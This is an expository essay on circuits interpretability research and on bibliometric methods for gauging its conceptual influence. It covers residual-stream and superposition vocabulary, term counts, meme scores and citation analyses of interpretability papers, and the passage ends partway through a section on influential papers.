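# Measuring the conceptual influence of circuits research through vocabulary, citations and surveys

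## The circuits program, its vocabulary, and what counts as conceptual influence

Circuits research is a branch of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation carried out by units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies them by weights, and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights come from training on data, and nobody chose them for a purpose, so an engineer can print out every one without learning why the network labels a photograph "dog". Circuits researchers try to find the explanation by looking for internal parts that represent something recognisable and tracing the connections between them, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to its source code.

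The circuits program is a line of interpretability research that began in 2020 with a series of articles in the online journal Distill and continued from 2021 at the AI company Anthropic. It produced findings and software, and it introduced or popularised terms such as "residual stream", "superposition" and "monosemantic". Whether these terms and the thinking behind them changed how researchers outside interpretability work is a separate question from whether the findings were right, and it is harder to answer.

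### From image models to language models

The program's first object of study was InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill invited researchers to go through it neuron by neuron, reasoning that 10,000 was a lot but within reach of a group effort. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), came out in March 2020 and put forward three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations and often respond to something a person can name. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs that carry out a recognisable computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

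The evidence came from a few detailed case studies. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The group also gave seven separate arguments that a family of neurons detects curves. For the last argument, they set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got a detector that behaved much like the original. The group acknowledged that it had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

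Olah and colleagues meant the three claims partly as statements of fact and partly as advice on useful ways to think about networks. It is fair to judge the program by its effect on other people's thinking, which was one of its stated aims from the first article.

The Distill thread ran until April 2021. Several of its researchers then moved to Anthropic. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the work switched from images to language that year but kept the label "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah had coined. Distill had gone on hiatus, so the group published on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The first paper there, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), studied small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. These had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3,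 a leading language model of the time, and left out one of the two standard kinds of layer.

Two further steps matter for the vocabulary. In September 2022 the group published a theory of why single neurons so often respond to many unrelated things. Two later papers with "monosemanticity" in their titles tried to separate these responses with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very long list. The October 2023 paper applied the method to a one-layer transformer. In May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token (a word or piece of a word). The method was also wasteful, since about 65 per cent of the features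 on the longest list never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from the long-term goal of fully understanding networks towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### The vocabulary

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token in its text, and the residual stream is that running vector. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

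x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

x_l is the vector as it reaches layer l, and F(x_l) is what the layer adds to it. No layer replaces the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer reads from the stream when it takes in the vector and writes to the stream when it adds its contribution. For example, a stream of only two numbers might start at (1, 0). An early layer writes (0, 3), and the stream becomes (1, 3). A later layer with reading weights (0, 1) computes 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3, which recovers what the early layer wrote and ignores the first number. If the later layer then writes (0, −3), the second slot returns to zero and other layers can use it. The 2021 paper reports hints of this kind of clearing in trained models. Real streams hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, so layers have plenty of room to exchange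 information without interfering with one another.

People already often called these vectors the "embedding". The group preferred "residual stream" because it stresses that each layer adds to the vectors, and because they believed that the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens.

An induction head is an attention head (a component that moves information from one token's stream to another's) that continues a repeated pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of ABABA, after which a model should predict B. The mechanism uses two heads in successive layers. The earlier head records in each token's stream which token came just before it. At the final A, the later head, which is the induction head, searches for a position whose record shows that A came before it, finds a B there, and raises the probability of B as the next token. Because the later head relies on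 the earlier head's output, induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single interpretable concept. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Monosemantic examples are easiest to find among the features that Templeton and colleagues extracted, one of which is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. The circuits group's 2020 glossary gave "pure" as the opposite of "polysemantic", but "monosemantic" later replaced it.

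Superposition is the arrangement in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. To fit in three features, point them 120 degrees apart, each with length 1:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it is −1/2 for every pair here. If only the first feature is present, the stored vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two false readings are negative, and the usual next step in a network, the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so only the first feature remains. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half strength. If all three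 are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a formal test. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, the representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. In the example, WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, so each row sums to zero and the matrix has no inverse.

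They then checked whether training produces such arrangements on its own. They gave small networks five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. This demonstrates superposition in toy models, but the group wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They did not present the basic idea as new.

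People easily confuse polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, with superposition, which is one explanation for it. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* sets out the distinction. The observation seemed well supported for years. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's behaviour.

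One of the people who proposed this explanation now disputes it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread their original evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature spreading over neurons that mainly detect dogs, supposedly to be read back later. According to Cammarata, nothing later in the network reads that combination. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported that he has also reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron, because cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped outline and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames. A technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability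 at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2021 transformer paper, said Cammarata's essay was "not a significant update" to the big picture and defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

Superposition in real networks is therefore best treated as a contested hypothesis. It could still be influential, since a mistaken idea can redirect a field as much as a correct one. Cammarata writes that the old evidence convinced much of the field, including him, but he means interpretability researchers. Whether the idea has influenced people outside that group remains an open question.

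### Four things a researcher can take

A researcher elsewhere in machine learning might use a tool from circuits research, such as by training a sparse autoencoder or running the notebook that came with the toy models. They might cite a result, as when a paper on in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt) refers to the discovery of induction heads. They might also borrow a term, writing "residual stream" where "hidden state" would have worked, or use an idea from the research in their own reasoning.

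That last possibility is the least visible. For example, Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. An engineer who has learned to think this way may ask whether a new component will crowd out the existing ones, and may build it differently as a result. The engineer need not use the paper's terms or remember where the idea came from.

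Conceptual influence is a change in how researchers describe, explain or design models. Its only direct signs are borrowed words and reasoning. Tools and results can spread without it. For example, a team can use a sparse autoencoder as a filter without having an opinion on superposition.

The influence of a framing is hard to trace because authors can adopt a way of thinking without recording where it came from. Software dependencies are easier to trace, since a program that relies on a library has to name it, usually with a version number, and stops working if the library is missing. Code doesn't help in this case because the 2021 paper redescribed the transformer in mathematically equivalent terms. Someone who thinks in terms of a residual stream can write the same model, line for line, as someone who has never heard of one.

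The program's way of publishing adds to the problem. Besides papers, Anthropic put out exercises, informal notes, rough recorded talks and regular collections of small updates, and someone who learned the vocabulary from a video may not think to cite it. The 2021 group also did not claim that its conceptual points were new, and noted that many were already present, explicitly or not, in other papers. An author who wants to credit one of these ideas could therefore cite a different paper.

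### Four positions and three questions

No published study seems to have measured the influence of the circuits program by itself. The closest, by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, covers all interpretability and analysis research in language processing, so its figures could show strong influence even if circuits work had contributed very little.

There are four positions on how to judge the circuits program's conceptual influence without a direct measurement. The first is to count terms, because if "residual stream" appears in papers on unrelated subjects, the ideas behind it have probably spread too. The second is to read citations and the sentences around them to see what later authors use the work for. The third is to ask researchers what changed their minds, since much of that change is never published. The fourth is that most of the credit belongs to earlier work, whose ideas the circuits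 program renamed and passed on.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether people who use the terms also use the ideas. Terms can spread as fashion, in which case counting them shows little about conceptual influence. The second is whether a missing citation means missing influence. If researchers routinely absorb ideas without citing them, low citation counts prove little. The third and hardest is whether the terms, or others serving the same purpose, would have spread anyway. This question concerns counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Neither term counts nor citation counts measure it directly. A survey can at least collect people's opinions on it, though these would be guesses.

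## The case for counting terms

Counting terms can help measure influence because people tend to learn technical terms from others. An engineer could see from a transformer's code that every layer adds to the same running vector and still have no reason to call that vector a stream. Someone who writes "residual stream" has almost certainly picked up the phrase from a person or text that already used it. Each use is therefore evidence of contact, and the more distinctive the term, the fewer places it could have originated.

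Citations are also evidence of contact with earlier work, but authors often leave them out. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers from 1901 to 2023 for the first appearance of each word and phrase, then for later papers that reused it. For a random sample of 10,000 new phrases, they compared about a million papers that reused a phrase with similar papers that did not. The reusing papers were about 45 times as likely to cite the paper that introduced the phrase, so shared wording is associated with acknowledged influence. But both citation rates were very low, at 0.94 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Even among papers that reused a phrase within five years, only 6.48 per cent cited the paper that introduced it.

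Some of that gap is probably error. The first paper to use a phrase in its abstract is not always the one that introduced the idea, as Arts and colleagues acknowledge, and some later authors who used the phrase will not have drawn on that paper. But even if the true rate were several times higher, a citation count would miss most of the people who adopted the word.

Counting terms also scales well. A program can run the same search over every paper in a collection, including papers whose authors never thought about where a term came from, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search.

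### How a count would work

The analyst should fix the list of terms and spellings before looking at any results. The list should include the plural and hyphenated forms of "residual stream", and "monosemanticity" and "mono-semantic" as well as "monosemantic". The software that Arts and colleagues used treats a hyphenated word as a single word, so it would not count "residual-stream activations" as a use of "residual stream". The analyst should leave out "feature" and "circuit", two of the circuits program's most basic words, because "feature" was already common in machine learning papers, and "circuit" in electronics papers, long before 2020.

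The collection of papers to search should contain full texts. In a paper on a faster attention layer, the term "residual stream" may appear only once, in the methods section, while the abstract covers speed and accuracy. Arts and colleagues used only titles and abstracts because publishers restrict access to the rest. Their measures still worked with titles alone but were less accurate, so it is reasonable to expect full texts to add something. The collection should also include preprints and conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work.

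The analyst then removes the interpretability papers, since the question is whether the vocabulary has spread beyond them. Borderline cases are easy to find. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They then used a sparse autoencoder to turn "polysemantic" activations into more "monosemantic" ones before estimating which inputs had affected the diagnosis. The team includes researchers in psychiatry and psychology, and a filter based on department or subject would count the paper as evidence that the vocabulary had spread into medicine. But its main contribution is a way of explaining models, so the analyst has to remove it. A careful count would list such papers separately instead of discarding them, because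 the words have still reached clinical neuroscience.

If the analyst filters out interpretability papers by looking for words like "monosemantic", this will also remove the papers that the count is meant to find. It would be safer to have someone judge each paper's main contribution from its title and abstract, with the listed terms blanked out.

The analyst then divides the number of remaining papers from each year by the number of transformer papers published that year. Otherwise, a term would appear to spread just because the field was growing. Transformer papers are a better denominator than all machine learning papers because people rarely have reason to mention a residual stream unless they are writing about a transformer or a closely related model.

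The last step is to date the first use, in the whole collection and for each author or research group. Authors revise preprints, so the search should cover the first version, not the latest. Publication dates also need checking. OpenAlex, the open database that Arts and colleagues used, gives 1 January as the date of about 30 million records, often because it has only the year. An error of a few months hardly matters for a word from 1933, but it can reverse the apparent order of events for a term that became popular after 2021. Dating also finds any uses of "residual stream" from before the circuits program adopted it, which bear on who deserves credit.

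### What a search for the field's name found

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) ran a simpler search for *Unboxing the Black Box*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability. They looked for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed, and ran into two problems, which they called broadness and exclusion.

The search is too broad and returns papers on other subjects. Biologists, physicists and engineers have long explained things by their mechanisms, and most of what PubMed returned concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a paper that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The search also misses papers that belong. Some researchers work on the right problems without knowing the label, and some methods acquired it late. Probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can predict a given property from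 a network's activations, is older than the label, but many people now count it as mechanistic. Much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums that the databases do not list.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried several combinations of search terms. "Mechanistic interpretability" alone was too broad, and adding "neural networks" excluded too much, so they added "machine learning" instead and presented results from Scopus only. This is a sensible compromise, but it would not necessarily exclude a paper like the one on glioblastoma, which used machine learning.

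The survey's Web of Science figures show why the denominator matters. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, nearly an eightfold rise. Over the same years "explainable artificial intelligence", the name of the wider field, went from 934 to 1,274 to 1,963. Relative to the wider field, the phrase rose from about 3.2 to 11.7 per thousand. That is a factor of 3.6, less than half the raw growth factor, and the starting point is only three papers. The survey also gives 24 as the number of Web of Science results for the phrase in April 2025, although its yearly figures add up to 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone. Whatever the reason, a count is hard to check unless it is published with the exact query, the fields searched and the date.

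A larger limitation is that "mechanistic interpretability" names a field, so its frequency mostly tracks how many people work in the field or write about it. An engineer who borrows "residual stream" to describe a new architecture need not mention mechanistic interpretability, so measuring conceptual influence requires counting the terms for individual concepts.

### Words with more than one meaning

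Some terms are easier to count than others. "Superposition" is among the most common terms in physics, where it means adding together waves or quantum states. In linguistics, a monosemantic word has one meaning and a polysemantic word has several. Restricting the search to papers on language models does not exclude these linguistic uses, because people who study language models also write about the meanings of words. "Residual stream" is more distinctive because it has no established everyday or physical meaning that would add many irrelevant results, but an analyst should still read a sample of its uses before trusting the total.

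For the ambiguous words, someone has to decide which sense each paper uses. One simple filter is to count "superposition" only where "neuron" or "feature" appears nearby, much as Arts and colleagues track pairs of words, such as "dna" with "microarray", as well as single words. A better filter is a classifier, a program trained on sentences that people have labelled by sense. It will make mistakes, but an analyst who knows how often it makes them can correct the total.

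Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of papers with the right sense that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of papers without it that the classifier leaves alone. If p is the true share of papers that use the word in the circuits sense, the flagged share q has two parts:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for p gives:

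p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In an invented example, a classifier with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 13 per cent of 1,000 papers. The corrected share is (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 9.4 per cent, so about 94 papers really use the word in the circuits sense. The classifier catches about 85 of them, but it also flags about 45 of the other 906. Roughly a third of the 130 flagged papers are therefore false alarms, despite the classifier's high sensitivity and specificity.

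The correction is sensitive to specificity when the true share is small. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 130 flags would imply a share of only 3.75 per cent. Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 papers and an estimate of 9.4 per cent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 12 per cent, even if both error rates were known exactly. A term's use is hardest to measure in its early years, because a classifier with specificity 0.95 will flag about 5 per cent of papers even in a year when nobody used the term.

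A changing mix of papers can do more harm than a constant error. If papers on quantum machine learning became more common from one year to the next, more papers would use "superposition" in the physical sense, the classifier's specificity would fall, and the corrected figures would show a false rise in the circuits sense. To prevent this, the analyst would need to label a new sample each year and recalculate the error rates. Counting "residual stream" avoids most of this work, which is a good reason to base the main count on it and treat "superposition" as supporting evidence.

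### The meme score

Even a clean count treats every use alike, so a word that spreads from paper to paper can have the same total as one that authors arrive at separately. In *Inheritance Patterns in Citation Networks Reveal Scientific Memes*, Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014) proposed a score that uses citations to distinguish the two. They define a meme as a short piece of text that recurs in papers that cite earlier papers containing it.

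Take a phrase and call any paper that contains it a carrier. Every paper in the collection either cites at least one carrier or cites none, which gives two rates:

sticking factor = (papers that use the phrase and cite a carrier) / (all papers that cite a carrier)

sparking factor = (papers that use the phrase and cite no carrier) / (all papers that cite no carrier)

The sticking factor is the chance that a paper uses the phrase if it cites a paper that does. The sparking factor is the chance that a paper uses the phrase without citing one that does. The propagation score is the sticking factor divided by the sparking factor. The meme score is the propagation score multiplied by the phrase's frequency, the share of all papers that contain it.

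In another invented collection of 100,000 papers, 4,000 cite a carrier and 800 of those use the term, so the sticking factor is 0.2. The term also appears in 480 of the other 96,000 papers, so the sparking factor is 0.005. The propagation score is 0.2 / 0.005 = 40, so a paper that cites a carrier is 40 times as likely to use the term as one that does not. In total, 1,280 papers use the term, a frequency of 0.0128, so the meme score is 40 × 0.0128 = 0.512.

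That last number means little by itself. A word that appeared in every paper would score higher, because both factors would equal 1 and so would the meme score. The score is useful for ranking phrases within one collection. For a single term such as "residual stream", the propagation score and the frequency are more informative when reported separately.

The meme score is too high for very rare phrases. Suppose only two of the 100,000 papers contain a phrase, and one cites the other. The sticking factor is 1, the sparking factor is 1 in 99,999, and the meme score is about 2, nearly four times that of the term with 1,280 users. Kuhn and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary papers, usually three that contain every phrase and cite nothing and three that contain no phrase and cite everything. The rare phrase's score drops to about 0.125, while the common term's only falls from 0.512 to 0.508.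 They also adjust for fragments of longer phrases. The word "littlest" scores well in physics only because it belongs to "the littlest Higgs model", and "stream" could score too high in the same way because of "residual stream".

Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on nearly half a million titles and abstracts from the *Physical Review* journals. Two doctoral students with physics degrees judged the 150 top-scoring phrases, mixed with 300 phrases drawn at random in two batches. Both students accepted 81 per cent of the top phrases as important physics concepts, compared with 25 and 19 per cent of the random batches. The team also compared the ranking with a list of 5,178 physics terms from Wikipedia. The list included about 70 per cent of the top 10 phrases and about 40 per cent of the top 50. Rankings based on plain frequency or on sudden changes in frequency did considerably worse. According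 to APS Physics' *Measuring the Spread of Ideas through the Physical Review*, "quantum", "graphene" and "traffic flow" received similar scores although their frequencies differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

These are good results for a formula that uses no knowledge of physics, but they only test whether high-scoring phrases are real concepts, which nobody doubts in the case of "residual stream". The score cannot identify who deserves credit for a phrase, because any paper that contains the phrase counts as a carrier. If all 800 inheriting papers in the example had taken the term from one popular survey, or from a paper with no connection to circuits research, the score would still be 0.512. An analyst could count only circuits papers as carriers. The score would then relate to the circuits program, but it would also depend on authors citing circuits papers, and they do so unreliably,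 which was one reason for counting words in the first place.

A related weakness is that the score can halve when a term becomes so familiar that authors stop citing a source for it. Suppose the 4,000 papers that cite a carrier stay as they were, but 4,800 of the other 96,000 use the term instead of 480. The total using it rises to 5,600, more than four times as many as before, yet the sparking factor rises to 0.05, the propagation score falls to 4, and the meme score falls to 0.224. Gaps in the database also lower the score. If a database leaves out the papers on the circuits group's own website, an author who cites only those papers appears to have come up with the term alone.

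### Reuse, and shifts in the language of a field

A simpler way to credit a source is to find the paper that introduced a phrase and count the later papers that reuse it. Arts and colleagues give a paper one point for each new phrase, plus one for every later paper that reuses that phrase. A paper with two new phrases, one reused by ten papers and the other by three, would score 11 + 4 = 15.

They checked the measure on 584 papers linked to Nobel prizes, each paired with a paper from the same year and journal and, where possible, the same subfield. They then used a statistical model to pick out the prize papers. When the model had only background facts, such as a paper's length and number of references, 66 per cent of its picks were right. Adding the reuse of new phrases raised this to 74 per cent, while adding a well-known citation-based index of disruptiveness raised it only to 67 per cent.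 They also measured how far a paper's whole text lay from earlier work, using a language model that can take account of synonyms and context, but this did no better than the background facts. The reuse of new phrases was therefore the best evidence of the three, at least for discoveries important enough to win a Nobel prize.

In the same data, only 1.6 per cent of new phrases ever reach 120 later papers. If "residual stream" reached that many papers outside interpretability, it would be a success by the standards of science as a whole. A full-text search would make that easier, though, because the data cover only phrases in titles and abstracts.

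The method suits some circuits terms better than others. "Superposition" and "monosemantic" were old words put to a new use, so a search for first appearances would trace them to physicists and linguists. The method also misses discoveries whose papers did not introduce a new phrase where it searches. For example, the measures missed the papers behind the 2004 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, on how cells use a molecule called ubiquitin to mark proteins for destruction.

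Researchers are also extending text measures. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, look for scientific ideas in the wording of patents, where citations mainly mark out a legal claim. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) uses language models instead of word counts to represent the content of whole papers. However, it checks its measures against citation counts and disruption, so they are subject to some of the uncertainty about what citations mean.

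*Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (Gerow, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tracks the language of whole fields. It uses a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, which can change from one period to the next. A paper has high influence if its words anticipate these changes. Suppose the word "stream" became four times as likely in a topic about transformer design between 2021 and 2024. Papers that already used it heavily in 2021 would get part of the credit. The model also estimates how much of a paper's influence is associated with its author, institution and journal.

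In a collection of 251,382 physics papers, influence on later language had a correlation of only 0.32 with citation counts, so the two measures overlap but pick out different papers. More than half of the comments and replies in physics journals had many citations and little influence on later language. In computational linguistics, the most cited paper introduced the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar, and its impact came from that resource rather than from new concepts. The difference between using a sparse autoencoder and thinking in terms of superposition is similar, and it is the best reason to prefer a language measure for conceptual influence.

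Gerow and colleagues also estimate what a topic would look like without a given paper. They subtract the paper's estimated effect from the topic's word probabilities and measure how much this changes them. The calculation does not allow for someone else publishing the same idea a year later, so it is more modest than Gerow's description in UChicago News of being able to "simulate the future without a given document from the past".

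The model is also difficult to apply to a young field. It overestimates the influence of the earliest papers in any collection because it attributes to them ideas that they took from papers published before the collection begins. Gerow and colleagues set aside physics papers from before 1942 for this reason. If a collection of transformer papers began in 2020, the model would overestimate the influence of the circuits program's founding articles in the same way. The collection would have to begin well before then and include earlier work on neural networks.

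All of these methods can miss an idea that spreads under other names. Jinson, Maienschein and Laubichler (2026) examined one such case in *A computational case study of Günter Blobel's idea of protein topogenesis*. In 1980 Blobel, a cell biologist, proposed an account of how proteins reach their places in a cell and called it "protein topogenesis". The term never caught on. A Scopus search returned 51 results for it, against 208,850 for "protein localization". Someone who only counted uses of the term would conclude that Blobel's paper had almost no effect.

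Jinson and colleagues searched instead for words from the definition. They recorded the words that appeared within five words of "membrane" in three sets of papers: 127 that cited Blobel, 119 that cited two related papers from the same period, and 104 highly cited papers from the wider field, none of which cited Blobel's paper. In 1984–86, combinations such as "membrane" with "bound" or "outer" were common among the papers citing Blobel and rare in the wider field. By 1988–90, the wider field had come close to that earlier pattern. The timing fits the claim that Blobel's way of talking spread without his term or his name. But the evidence is thin, because the wider-field samples held only about 20 papers per period, and cell biologists might have begun to combine "membrane" and "bound" for many reasons.

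The technique would transfer easily to the circuits program. A researcher could adopt the 2021 paper's picture of layers that read and write but keep the older name "hidden state", and a search for "residual stream" would miss them. Searching papers from before and after 2021 for "read" or "write" within a few words of "hidden state" or "embedding" would find such researchers. It would also return many sentences about computer memory, so someone would have to label a sample by hand and correct the total, as with "superposition".

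## The case for citations

Unlike a word, a citation identifies its source. An engineer who writes "residual stream" may have learned the phrase from the 2021 transformer paper, a lecture or a colleague, and a term count cannot distinguish these cases. If the engineer cites the paper, the two documents are definitely linked, and the engineer must have come across the earlier one by the date of the later one. A citation can also reveal influence that a term search would miss because the author still writes "hidden state" instead of "residual stream".

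A person can also read the sentences around a citation, which often show whether the author took a result or an idea from the 2021 paper.

### A graph of 185,384 papers

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studies how interpretability and analysis (IA) research affects the rest of natural language processing (NLP), using a citation analysis and a survey of 138 people in the field. Its IA category includes any paper that aims for a deeper understanding of how NLP models, methods or systems behave or work internally. That covers studies of bias and robustness that don't examine a model's internals, so circuits research is a small part of the category.

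They began with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. They then used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to fetch every work that cites or is cited by one of these papers. This gave a graph of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

Both conferences sort papers into tracks, such as dialogue or machine translation, and have had an IA track since 2020. Mosbach and colleagues merged the changing track names into 27 tracks and counted 477 IA papers. Most papers in the graph came from elsewhere and had no track, so the team trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. The classifier could not learn all 27, so they kept the 11 it handled best, including IA, and grouped the others together.

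The classifier's F1 score was 0.61 on test papers. F1 combines precision, the share of papers given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of papers deserving a label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Many papers would fit several tracks, and in most of the errors the team inspected, the predicted track was plausible.

The classifier's ability to tell IA papers from the rest matters most here. It recognised 82 of 105 IA papers that survey respondents had suggested (78.1 per cent), and correctly classified 488 of 556 hand-annotated papers (87.8 per cent). The second result is hard to interpret because Mosbach and colleagues describe 506 of the 556 as non-IA. By that count, labelling every paper non-IA would have been right 91 per cent of the time.

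They also report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.42 for the same papers, which don't fit the other figures. A classifier that found 42 per cent of 50 IA papers and wrongly added none would have classified 527 papers correctly. Precision and recall may have been swapped, in which case the classifier found all 50 IA papers but wrongly added 68 others. Or the team may have picked the 506 papers as non-IA and then found, on reading them, that 68 were IA. Wrongly adding papers to IA would make citations from outside IA look rarer than they are, while missing IA papers would make them look more common.

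### Who cites interpretability papers

According to the classifier, most citations to IA papers come from outside IA. Mosbach and colleagues checked this without the classifier, using only papers whose tracks they knew. Of the 2,283 citations to IA work in those papers, 846 come from other IA papers and 1,437, or 62.9 per cent, come from outside IA. The 62.9 per cent figure is the most reliable in the citation analysis.

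IA accounts for 477 of the roughly 7,000 papers that the team lists by track, or about 7 per cent, but for 37 per cent of the citations to IA work. IA researchers therefore cite one another about five times as often as expected from their share of the papers. Any small track will get most of its citations from outside unless it is very insular, and IA came near the middle when the team compared tracks on this measure. People outside IA do cite its work, but they cite work from other tracks in much the same way.

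Tracks differ a lot in how often their papers cite IA work. Among papers whose track is known, 11.2 per cent of the 723 references in papers on large language models went to IA work, compared with 1.3 per cent of the 1,828 references in papers on sentiment analysis. Papers on efficient methods and machine learning also cited IA relatively often. Researchers in these three areas design and train models, so these would be sensible places to look for influence on design.

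Mosbach and colleagues also compared how often people cite IA papers and papers from other tracks. Averages are misleading because a few papers collect a large share of all citations. The team used the citation success index, which Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, proposed for comparing journals. Chacon, Silva and Amancio (2020), in *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals*, applied it to subfields. The index is the probability that a random paper from a target group has more citations than a random paper from a reference group, with a tie counting as half:

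S = Σ_c [P_t(c) + p_t(c)/2] × p_r(c)

Here p_r(c) and p_t(c) are the shares of reference and target papers with exactly c citations, and P_t(c) is the share of target papers with more than c.

Suppose three IA papers have 2, 5 and 40 citations and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 9. The IA paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs and ties in one, so the index is 5.5/9, or 61 per cent. If the top IA paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, the IA average would rise from about 16 to about 1,336, but the index would stay at 61 per cent.

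For papers from 2023, the index for IA against machine translation was 57.1 per cent. IA scored above 50 per cent against most tracks, and only ethics and large language models came out ahead of it that year. In Milojević and colleagues' results for 16,000 journals, the index was about 70 per cent when one journal's impact factor, its average number of recent citations per paper, was twice another's. It passed 90 per cent only when the ratio was above about six. By comparison, 57.1 per cent is a modest lead, and it includes citations from other IA papers.

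The last measure, betweenness centrality, is meant to identify papers that connect different parts of a field. It measures how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose two translation papers are linked to each other, two dialogue papers are linked to each other, and an analysis paper is linked to all four. The four outer papers form six pairs. Four of these pair a translation paper with a dialogue paper, and their shortest paths run through the analysis paper, so its betweenness is 4/6, or 0.67.

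The values are tiny in a large graph. The median for IA papers since 2020 was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second to papers on large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Mosbach and colleagues take this as evidence that IA is central to the field.

*"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals* (Leydesdorff, 2007) tested the measure on 7,379 journals and found that it indicated interdisciplinarity only within local groups of journals and after a correction for size. Without that correction, large journals scored well because they had more links. Mosbach and colleagues checked for this problem and found a correlation of 0.328 between betweenness and citation counts, lower than the 0.509 they quote from Leydesdorff. This is somewhat reassuring, but a paper can still score highly without being influential. For example, an analysis paper that tests translation and dialogue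 models will cite both literatures, and those citations help make it a bridge between them.

### The most influential papers

To find out what kind of work IA affects, Mosbach and colleagues examined papers that Semantic Scholar labels as "highly influenced" by IA work. The label goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), for which an expert sorted 465 citations in computational linguistics into related work, comparison, use and extension. Valenzuela and colleagues counted use and extension as important, and these made up only 14.6 per cent of the citations.

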